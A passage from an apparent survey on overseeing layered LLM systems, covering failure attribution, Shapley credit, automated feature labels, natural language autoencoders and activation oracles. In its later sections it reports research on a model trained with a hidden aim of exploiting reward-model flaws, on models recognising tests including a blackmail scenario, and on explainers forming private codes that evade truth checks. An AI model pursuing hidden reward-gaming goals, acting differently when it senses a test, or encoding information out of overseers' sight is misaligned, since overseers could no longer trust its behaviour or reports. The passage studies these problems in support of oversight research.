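The benchmark ranks the steps in each trace by how many experts marked them. Each model reads the trace three times, and the researchers rank its answers in the same way. They compare the two rankings with a score from 0 to 1, which is highest when the model's ranking puts the steps marked by the most experts first. On hand-built traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On generated traces, they scored 0.79 and 0.31. Combining Claude's answers with those of two OpenAI models raised the score on the hand-built traces to 0.50.

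In and colleagues conclude that the models are capable enough, and that the poor results on Who&When came from its assumption of a single cause. This is partly convincing, because a judge that names a second real cause deserves credit and Who&When gives it none. But the new score also gives partial credit, so 0.44 is not comparable with an accuracy of 8.77%, and the models tested were newer. The 2026 results on Who&When also show that much of the early weakness disappeared without a change to the labels.

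The experts may have disagreed because several steps were each enough to cause the failure, or because some of their marks were wrong. Only rerunning the corrected steps could show which explanation is right, and the benchmark does not include reruns. Even with perfect reruns, an investigator might find that three different corrections would each have prevented the failure. Who&When allows for this and selects the earliest, but that is a convention, and an office could just as sensibly choose the step that is easiest to fix.

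### Sharing the credit among agents

Instead of looking for one culprit, an analyst can give each agent a share of the system's performance. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Let N be the set of n agents and v(S) the system's success rate when only the agents in S take part. Agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n−|S|−1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

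The first bracket is the weight for a group S, and the second is the amount that agent i adds to that group. The weights make the result equal i's average contribution over every order in which the agents could join.

Suppose a small benefits system has an extractor E that reads the documents, an assessor A that applies the rules, and a checker C. The rate of correct decisions is 0.2 with either E or A alone and 0 with C alone. It is 0.8 with E and A together, 0.3 with C and either one of them, and 0.9 with all three. The table shows how much each agent adds to the rate, for each order in which the agents can be added.

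| Order of joining | E adds | A adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, A, C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| E, C, A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A, E, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A, C, E | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C, E, A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, A, E | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.067 |

The averages add up to 0.9, the success rate of the full team. A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one agent at a time from the full team and records the drop in success. It gives 0.6 for E, 0.6 for A and 0.1 for C, a total of 1.3. This exceeds 0.9 because E and A achieve most of their success only together, and leave-one-out credits each of them with all of that joint success. Both methods rank the agents in the same order here.

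Exact Shapley values require a result for every possible group, and n agents form 2ⁿ groups. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) reduces the work by sampling groups, and uses the method to score the tools available to a single agent. With eight tools, it needs about 130 runs instead of 256. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced similarity to the original answer by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. But the method also uses this similarity as v(S), so a tool that led the agent to a wrong answer would get a high score too. The tests used only a handful of prompts.

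*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that needs no reruns. A model reads one trace and maps which agent introduced each piece of information in the final output and which agents that information passed through. The method then computes each agent's share from this map. In a three-agent medical system, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than the full calculation and gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.814. The result depends on the model drawing the map correctly, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that there is a single correct map. They also found agents that contributed little to the content but caused a large loss when they failed.

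### How the analyst's choices change the ranking

A contribution score depends on how the analyst sets up the calculation. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied what they did to an agent, which groups they compared and what they measured. Their main experiments used teams of four to six agents on four benchmarks, covering office work, research, programming and planning in Minecraft.

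To estimate an agent's contribution, an analyst can remove it, swap its underlying model, improve its instructions, or ask a judge to imagine the system without it. In teams with a lead agent, removal tests assigned most of the importance to a few agents, especially the lead, because the system may not function without them. Swapping models distributed importance more evenly. The agent ranked most important by one test may therefore not be the best one to improve. Average success was 44.2% when removal scores determined which agent received better instructions, and 48.0% when the choice was based on the measured effect of better instructions.

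Asking a judge to imagine the removal took little compute but was unreliable. On the Minecraft tasks, the judges' predictions differed from the real outcome in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because they predicted success where the system failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Failure attribution may have the same problem, since most of its methods also ask a model to imagine a run that never happened. Imagining a corrected step may be easier than imagining a missing agent, but that would need to be tested.

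The choice of groups often mattered less. Leave-one-out and Shapley values usually gave similar rankings, and leave-one-out needed between a twelfth and a half as much computation. The rankings differed on the office tasks, where two agents had the same job. Both agents had leave-one-out scores near zero because either could do the work if the other was removed. Shapley values also account for smaller groups with only one of the two agents, where that agent was useful.

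The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of agents by their influence on the outcome. Lu and colleagues swapped the model behind each agent in MDTeamGPT, a team of medical agents, and measured both diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions. The two rankings were almost the reverse of each other. Swapping the specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other swap. Swapping the models of three agents together raised the ethics score by four percentage points without reducing accuracy. Removing agents, rather than swapping their models, lowered the ethics score.

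### Investigating the benefits claim

An investigator of the man's refused claim should first work out from the file whether he qualified. An error can be called decisive only by comparison with the correct outcome, and knowing that outcome can also help a judge find the error. The judge can then read the trace and suggest which model made the error. Each of the seven models writes only once, so finding the step where the error occurred also identifies the model. On Who&When's short traces, the best methods find that step about half the time, which is accurate enough to guide an investigation but not to conclude that a particular model was responsible.

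Rerunning is easier here than for the web agents in the benchmarks, because the ensemble only reads a file and writes text. The office must have kept every draft and instruction, and must have access to the same model versions. Suppose the judge identifies the second-layer draft that inferred hidden income as the likely cause. The investigator runs the aggregator a hundred times with the original draft and a hundred times with a replacement that asks for the payslip. This takes only 200 new texts, because only the aggregator runs after the second layer. If there are 60 refusals with the original draft and 15 with the replacement, the draft had a large effect.

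That result would not rule out other causes. The aggregator could have rejected the inference, so correcting its step might also have saved the claim. The office may also have forgotten to tell the models what to do about missing documents. A method that has to choose among the agents would still pick one, and the engineer might replace a model when adding a sentence to the instructions would have been enough.

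Shapley values are less useful for a single claim. Even with the aggregator always in place, the other six models form 64 groups, so running each group a hundred times would take 6,400 runs on one man's file. Shapley values make more sense as averages over many claims, when the office is deciding which models to keep.

Judges' verdicts may also be more useful when combined across many cases. In the 2025 tests, all three prompting methods usually picked the wrong step in a hand-built trace, but the agent they most often identified as responsible was the same one the experts most often identified. An office with a few hundred overturned refusals could count verdicts in the same way to check whether one second-layer model repeatedly treats missing payslips as hidden income.

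## How good are the labels that models write for the parts of other models?

Failure attribution can identify the model that made an error, but the trace shows only what that model read and wrote. To learn what happened in between, researchers study the model's activations and try to break them into parts small enough to describe in a few words. Since 2023, they have used other language models to write these descriptions. (Newer methods try to put a whole activation into words at once.) An overseer who relies on these labels needs to know whether they are right, and the usual scores are weaker evidence of that than they seem.

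### Neurons and features

A neuron is a unit inside a model that produces one number for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and it fires when that number is above zero. A neuron that fired only on days of the week would be easy to label, but many fire on several unrelated things. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found about five distinct themes per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in two smaller models. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more properties than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

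A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of fixed directions, called features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at a time.

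Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

The largest autoencoder has too many features to label by hand. About 65% of them never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, but labelling the remaining 12 million or so would take a person about 100 working years at one minute each. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that using models to label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Each different model in a layered ensemble would need its own set of labels.

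### How a model writes and scores a label

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record how strongly the feature fires on each token.
2. Collect the passages in which it fires most strongly.
3. Show them to an explainer, which writes a short label such as "days of the week".
4. Give the label and some other passages to a second model, the scorer, which predicts where the feature will fire.
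5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activity.

In the original version, the scorer predicts a number for every token. If aₜ is the feature's real activity on token t, pₜ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is the correlation

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means that predicted and real activity rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

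Predicting a feature's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) introduced two yes/no tests. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label. In one worked example, the label is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The right answer is yes for a passage with "tight end" marked and no for one with "about" and "men" marked.

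Balanced accuracy is a common score for such tests. It is the average of the share of correct passages that the scorer accepts and the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. If 20 passages are correct and five are not, a scorer that accepts every passage is right 80% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

### From single labels to agents that revise them

Steven Bills and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023, in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model and scored its own labels. Over 1,000 labels, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Human-written labels were better than GPT-4's. GPT-4's scores rose when it thought of possible counterexamples and revised its labels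 after seeing how the neurons responded to them.

Liu and colleagues automate that revision with agents, which first split a neuron's behaviour into separate themes, then rewrite the label for each theme over several rounds, using the correlation score as feedback. Revision raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every model and layer they tested, for example from 0.600 to 0.663 in an early layer of Gemma-2-2b.

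Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that designs its own experiments. For each candidate label, it writes 12 texts that should make the feature fire and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the label where the predictions fail. One feature was labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the agent's tests showed that it responded mainly to informal French phrasing. When several labels fit a feature about equally well, the agent reports all of them.

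A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are less impressive than they look because the agent could make up to four revisions. If the original and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence because all four revisions ranked above the original label. But the ranking used the same family of scores that guided the revisions, so the value of the result depends on what those scores measure.

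### Scoring well without reading the label

A high score should mean that the label helped the scorer predict the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a simple rule could do as well without using the label or the text.

The main test used fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, a public website for features and their labels. In passages where the feature fires, the fuzzing software marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's peak activity. In incorrect passages, where the feature does not fire, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with any activity in the firing passages, rounded up. More tokens have some activity than reach 30% of the peak, so incorrect passages get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

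Chen's rule rejects a passage if it has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to incorrect passages, and accepts it otherwise. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. The rule has an unfair advantage, because Chen supplied the number of marks. A version without that number, which rejects the passages with the most marks in each set, still reached 0.905. In a preregistered test on 500 further features, this version scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, there were too few stored results to tell whether this version beats the language models.

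The model scorers had probably not been counting marks. When Chen gave the incorrect passages the same pattern of marks as the correct ones, the rule fell to chance, at 0.499, but Llama-3.1-70B's score changed by only 0.001. Even so, nobody can tell from a score of 0.838 alone how much the label contributed, because a rule that ignores the label can score higher on the same passages.

Chen also built a cleaner test from ordinary web text, cutting each passage at a random point so that the scorer could not use the position of the peak as a clue. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation with real activity of 0.331 when it had the feature's own label and 0.013 when it had another feature's label. For an open 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. The labels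 therefore carry information, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity.

Chen's conclusion applies only to the level of the scores, not to published rankings of features or autoencoders. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the Neuronpedia passages and on the cleaner ones, with a rank correlation of 0.732. In one published comparison between two autoencoders, removing the telltale marks left the gap almost unchanged. These results are weak reassurance, because the test for distorted rankings was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a cue in the data, the test failed to flag a problem in all 200 trials.

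Feature rankings can also change with the random choice of passages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing the text collection, the random choice of passages, the explainer or the wording of the label. On the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in the correlation score, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. On three of the four scores they tested, the ten best-scoring features under one random choice overlapped with the ten best under another no more than expected by chance. Fuzzing was the least reliable score overall and detection the most stable.

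Scores averaged over many features were more stable. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. An overseer can therefore put some trust in the average for a few hundred labels, but should not rely on a single label just because it scored well once.

### Good labels for models that have learned nothing

A label can also be accurate and still reveal nothing about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned parameters of Pythia models with random ones, trained sparse autoencoders on the results and labelled the features. The fuzzing scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but trained versions scored higher in the smallest models. Scores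 fell to near chance only in a control where the same word produced a different random input each time it appeared.

Labels for the features of a random network can be accurate. The network still responds consistently to each word, so a feature may fire on only one word, and a label that names that word will score highly. The average score does not show a difference that Heap and colleagues found between random and trained models. Features from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

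Randomising the autoencoder instead of the model gives a similar result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder at or close to random values during training. The best of these versions scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted changes to the model's output, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

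They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many the autoencoders found. In the more realistic of two set-ups, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. If real models behave similarly, much of what explainers label may be convenient ways to divide up an activation rather than parts that the model itself uses.

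### What a part does in the model

Most labels describe which texts make a part fire, but not how its firing affects the rest of the model, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged in 2023. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter or count sentences, and the same label would fit both.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the GPT-2 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They first checked the labels as descriptions, using texts written to fit each label and texts known to make the neuron fire. The neurons fired on 64% of the texts that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the texts that made them fire fitted the labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels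 still did far better than labels assigned at random, which matched almost nothing.

A label with such errors can still score highly because the original test used only ten passages, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages exposes the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

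Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons did what their labels implied. The model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". The researchers ran that sentence again, but gave selected neurons the values they have when the model reads "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words did much better, so the labels had lost useful information. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that neurons were also the wrong parts to label.

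Features have done better in this respect. Templeton and colleagues could change Claude 3 Sonnet's output in ways that matched a feature's label by raising or lowering the feature's activity. They chose their main examples partly because they were easy to interpret, so the results do not show how often this works for ordinary features.

A study of judge models, which often make the final decision in a layered ensemble, found features whose labels didn't reflect the information they contained. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models grade 1,600 news summaries that human experts had also rated. In each model, a few dozen features per criterion fired more often on good summaries or on bad ones. A simple classifier using those features usually agreed with the experts better than the judge's own scores did.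 For coherence, agreement rose from 0.500 with Gemma 3's own scores to 0.681 with the classifier, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the Neuronpedia labels for Gemma's features referred to numbers and code rather than summary quality, so someone searching the labels for "coherence" would have missed them. The study shows that these features contained information about quality, but not that the judge used them to choose its score.

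*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a label as a hypothesis and separates three claims that are easy to confuse and need separate tests. A feature may predict that a text is negative in tone, it may make the model write negatively when turned up, or the model may rely on it when judging tone. The agent described in *From Input to Output* (2026) addresses more than one of these claims by changing a feature's activity in passages where it fires, observing the effect on the output, and revising the label to describe both the passages and the effect.

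In the benefits example, suppose a feature labelled "concealed income" fires when the second-layer model reads that the payslip is missing. An investigator might take this as the explanation for the refusal. To test it, the investigator would need access to the model's activations to switch the feature off, then rerun the model enough times to see whether it still infers hidden income. If it does, the label may accurately describe a feature that did not affect the decision.

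### Agreement as a substitute for a known answer

Outside artificial data, nobody has a list of correct labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use agreement as a substitute, much as researchers who code interviews compare the judgments of several coders. In their system, three explainers from different companies label each feature, and the system scores each label in three ways: fuzzing, detection, and a measure of how close the label's meaning is to the passages. The system also shows the passages to a person, who can form an independent view.

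To measure agreement, the system splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. A group's weight counts in full if all three explainers contributed to it, by half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The agreement score is the sum of these counted weights divided by three. If two explainers write only "missing items" and the third writes "missing items" and "legal citations", the "missing items" group has a weight of 2.5 and the score is 2.5 ÷ 3, or 0.83.

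Three experts used the system on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b. Each expert inspected a few, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. Between 45% and 51% of the features had good labels by this method. Most of the others fired on passages with no discernible common pattern, so no explainer could have labelled them well.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by scores alone. To check both methods, they built a reference set of 233 features, with one researcher making the final decisions with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The scores rated 58% of the patternless features as well explained and identified only 10% as patternless, while individual experts identified between 67% and 87%. This is good evidence that people can find failures that automatic scores miss. However, the experts were worse than the scores at recognising good labels, and across all categories a single expert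 with a classifier did only slightly better than the scores, at 0.37 to 0.41 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining all three experts raised this to 0.62. The classifier's judgments were much less accurate than the experts' own, so the estimate that about half the labels are good is rough.

Models can share the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues recognise, so three explainers can agree on a wrong label because they all overlooked the same pattern. Their agreement can also influence the person checking the label. One expert read the explainers' shared word "missing" before looking at the passages, searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the label as inadequate. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The two experts who looked at the passages first did not have this problem.

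Correct labels don't reveal every fault. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label described its feature accurately, and only comparing the two features revealed that the autoencoder had split one pattern in an arbitrary place. Agreement about when a feature fires also can't establish what the feature does to the model's output, because all three explainers base their labels on the passages and none changes the feature to see what happens.

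## Can a model put another model's internal state into words?

A feature label covers only a small part of an activation, while newer explainers read the whole activation and describe it in a few short paragraphs. As with labels, nobody has a correct version to compare these paragraphs with, so researchers needed another way to score them. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, use a second model to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the original, the text must contain information about the activation, but its claims may still be false.

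### How the two models learn

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with three copies of one language model. The target is the model under study and never changes. The explainer receives one of the target's activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes text about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and outputs an activation.

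If h is the original activation, z the text and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of ‖h − R(z)‖². The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from guessing the average.

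Training has a starting phase (steps 1 and 2) and a main phase (steps 3 and 4, repeated many times):

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and summarises what a language model would probably be using to predict the next words.
2. The explainer learns to write Claude's summary when given the target's activation at the cut-off point. The reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The pair now explains about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
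3. The explainer writes several texts for each new activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the kind of text that led to a small error.
4. The reconstructor learns from the same texts to reduce its own error.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the starting phase, some runs ended in garbled text even though the variance explained went up. The explanations are readable because they begin as imitations of summaries that Claude wrote from the passage, without access to the activation.

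### Findings that other evidence confirmed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, which was the most obvious clue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in four other languages. They suspected that some faulty training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This strongly supports the method because the faulty data existed independently of the explainer's output.

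In another test, the researchers edited an explanation produced while Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version of the text and added the difference between the two to Opus 4.6's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6.

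The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment makes this less of a worry. The user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, although the edit included no number. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

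Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether explanations help an auditor. The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in the model that scores answers during training. This aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an auditing agent had to find their common cause. Agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. The explanations did not significantly increase the number of individual habits agents found.

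In this test the explainer started as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already contained the hidden knowledge. An auditor who only wants to discover the hidden aim may not care whether the explainer got it from the activation or from its own parameters, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what produced a particular output.

Anthropic also uses the explanations to check whether a model has recognised a test when its output does not mention it. The explanations indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected. But in a simulated blackmail scenario, the explanations indicated awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from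 each long response, and even the explanations for tokens next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it. An explanation that leaves something out is therefore weak evidence that the model did not represent it.

### How often the explanations are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and check each against the passage the target was reading. Claims about the general theme were true 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and claims about details such as quotations 24%. False claims were usually related to the passage. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the explainer named a famous chronicle that the text did not mention.

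These rates cover only claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it. An overseer would care more about claims such as "the model suspects hidden income", and nobody has measured how often those are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens, because such claims were more often true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation also harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but the trend was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

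### Starting from false descriptions

In August 2026, a group of researchers tested how much natural language autoencoders depend on Claude's summaries. They trained the autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One version started from normal summaries, and another started from nonsense that Claude was told to write, which was related to the passage but entirely false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged what share of the explainer's claims about 1,000 new texts were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

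| Summaries used at the start | Variance explained after starting phase | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after starting phase | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions ended up rebuilding activations almost equally well, but one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. In the normal version, the main phase improved the rebuilding but made the claims less plausible.

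Training removed content that didn't help rebuild the internal state. When every starting summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of 780 rounds. False descriptions remained, probably because they still contained useful information. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and a version trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 0.67 of the variance. The falsehoods may also have varied with the passage in a regular way the reconstructor learned to decode.

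The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, while Anthropic used 100,000 for the same model. Even the normal version's explanations were true much less often than those of Anthropic's explainer for Opus 4.6, so the exact rates probably do not apply to larger models. But that explainer explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either version here. The two truth measurements used different judges and texts, but variance explained still does not seem usable as a measure of truth.

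### Why good rebuilding does not guarantee true text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can pass the rebuilding test without explaining the activation, because the test checks only that the text contains enough information to identify it. Even a false sentence can pass. Suppose the explainer writes "the applicant is a student" whenever the target's activation represents a missing payslip. If the reconstructor has learned this pattern, it will rebuild the activation correctly, and training will not push the explainer to correct the sentence.

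In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such private codes in all five standard training runs on artificial data with known contents. A separately trained reconstructor that read the same texts relied far less on the false wording but still relied on the true claims. This suggests the codes were conventions between the two models that had trained together.

Dingeto tested the released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the rebuilding got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, though the test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined the rebuilding. The score seems to depend mostly on the gist, so an explainer can get most of the specifics wrong without losing much of its score.

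Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, which is good evidence against codes in word choice or order. The tests cannot rule out codes made of false statements, because a false statement such as "the applicant is a student", if accurately translated, is still false and just as informative to the reconstructor.

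More training does not solve this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), scores on two tests of useful content rose early in training and then fell, even as the rebuilding kept improving. One test checked whether explanations mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem, and the other checked whether they revealed when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing also had a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. Using the judge for 50 rounds at the end of training made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made the explanations vague, since vague claims are rarely false. The judge could check only claims about the passage and its likely continuation, so the reward did not directly improve claims about the target's reasoning.

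### Do explainers add anything to the input text?

Even a true explanation may be of little use if it only repeats the target model's input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested two earlier kinds of explainer. One, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into an ordinary model without further training. The other trains a model to answer questions about activations.

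They began with factual questions from earlier studies, such as what currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model given only the input text did as well as the trained explainer; both averaged 0.64 accuracy. On another model, it did better than the explainer, at 0.68 against 0.61. The researchers then reconstructed the input text from the activations and had a model answer from the reconstruction. This worked as well as the explainers on about half the tasks. High scores on these questions therefore do not show that an explainer has extracted any information beyond the input.

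For a stricter test, the researchers trained the target on biographies of invented people and gave it a prompt with only a person's name. A correct answer about that person's favourite food could then come only from what the target had learned. When both the people and their attributes were made up, both kinds of explainer scored zero on all six questions. When real foods and countries were assigned at random, the explainers were better at guessing the answers a name would suggest than the ones the target had learned. The researchers also reversed the test, so that the explainer knew about the invented people and the target did not. The trained explainer still gave the right answer 12% to 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been lucky, but the explainer could not have got them from the target, which knew nothing about these people.

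### Later replies

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied with a more broadly trained explainer. An activation oracle answers a specific question about one or more activations, such as "What is this person's favourite food?". They trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after a given point. On their version of the invented-people test, accuracy was about 14% for open models (5% without the training) and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never learned the biographies, so they must have extracted some of the target's knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information.

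The clearest evidence that explanations do more than repeat the input comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave identical prompts to models with different secret words and explained their activations with natural language autoencoders trained on the original models, which had no secret. On the shared text, the explanations named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither the input nor the explainer's own knowledge can account for this difference. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also recovered the secret word for most such models by explaining the difference between the trained model's activations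 and the original's.

These secrets came from training aimed at a single word, so they may be unusually easy to read. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the model received either a complete mathematics problem or one with a measurement missing. The oracle read the model's activations over 54 fragments that were worded identically in both cases. For 53 of them, it gave the same answer in both cases about whether information was missing. It never correctly identified what was missing. An oracle asked about the missing payslip could fail in the same way.

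*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that later versions of activation oracles are only slightly more capable than earlier ones. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on the model it will audit may cause it to miss the concept it is supposed to reveal.

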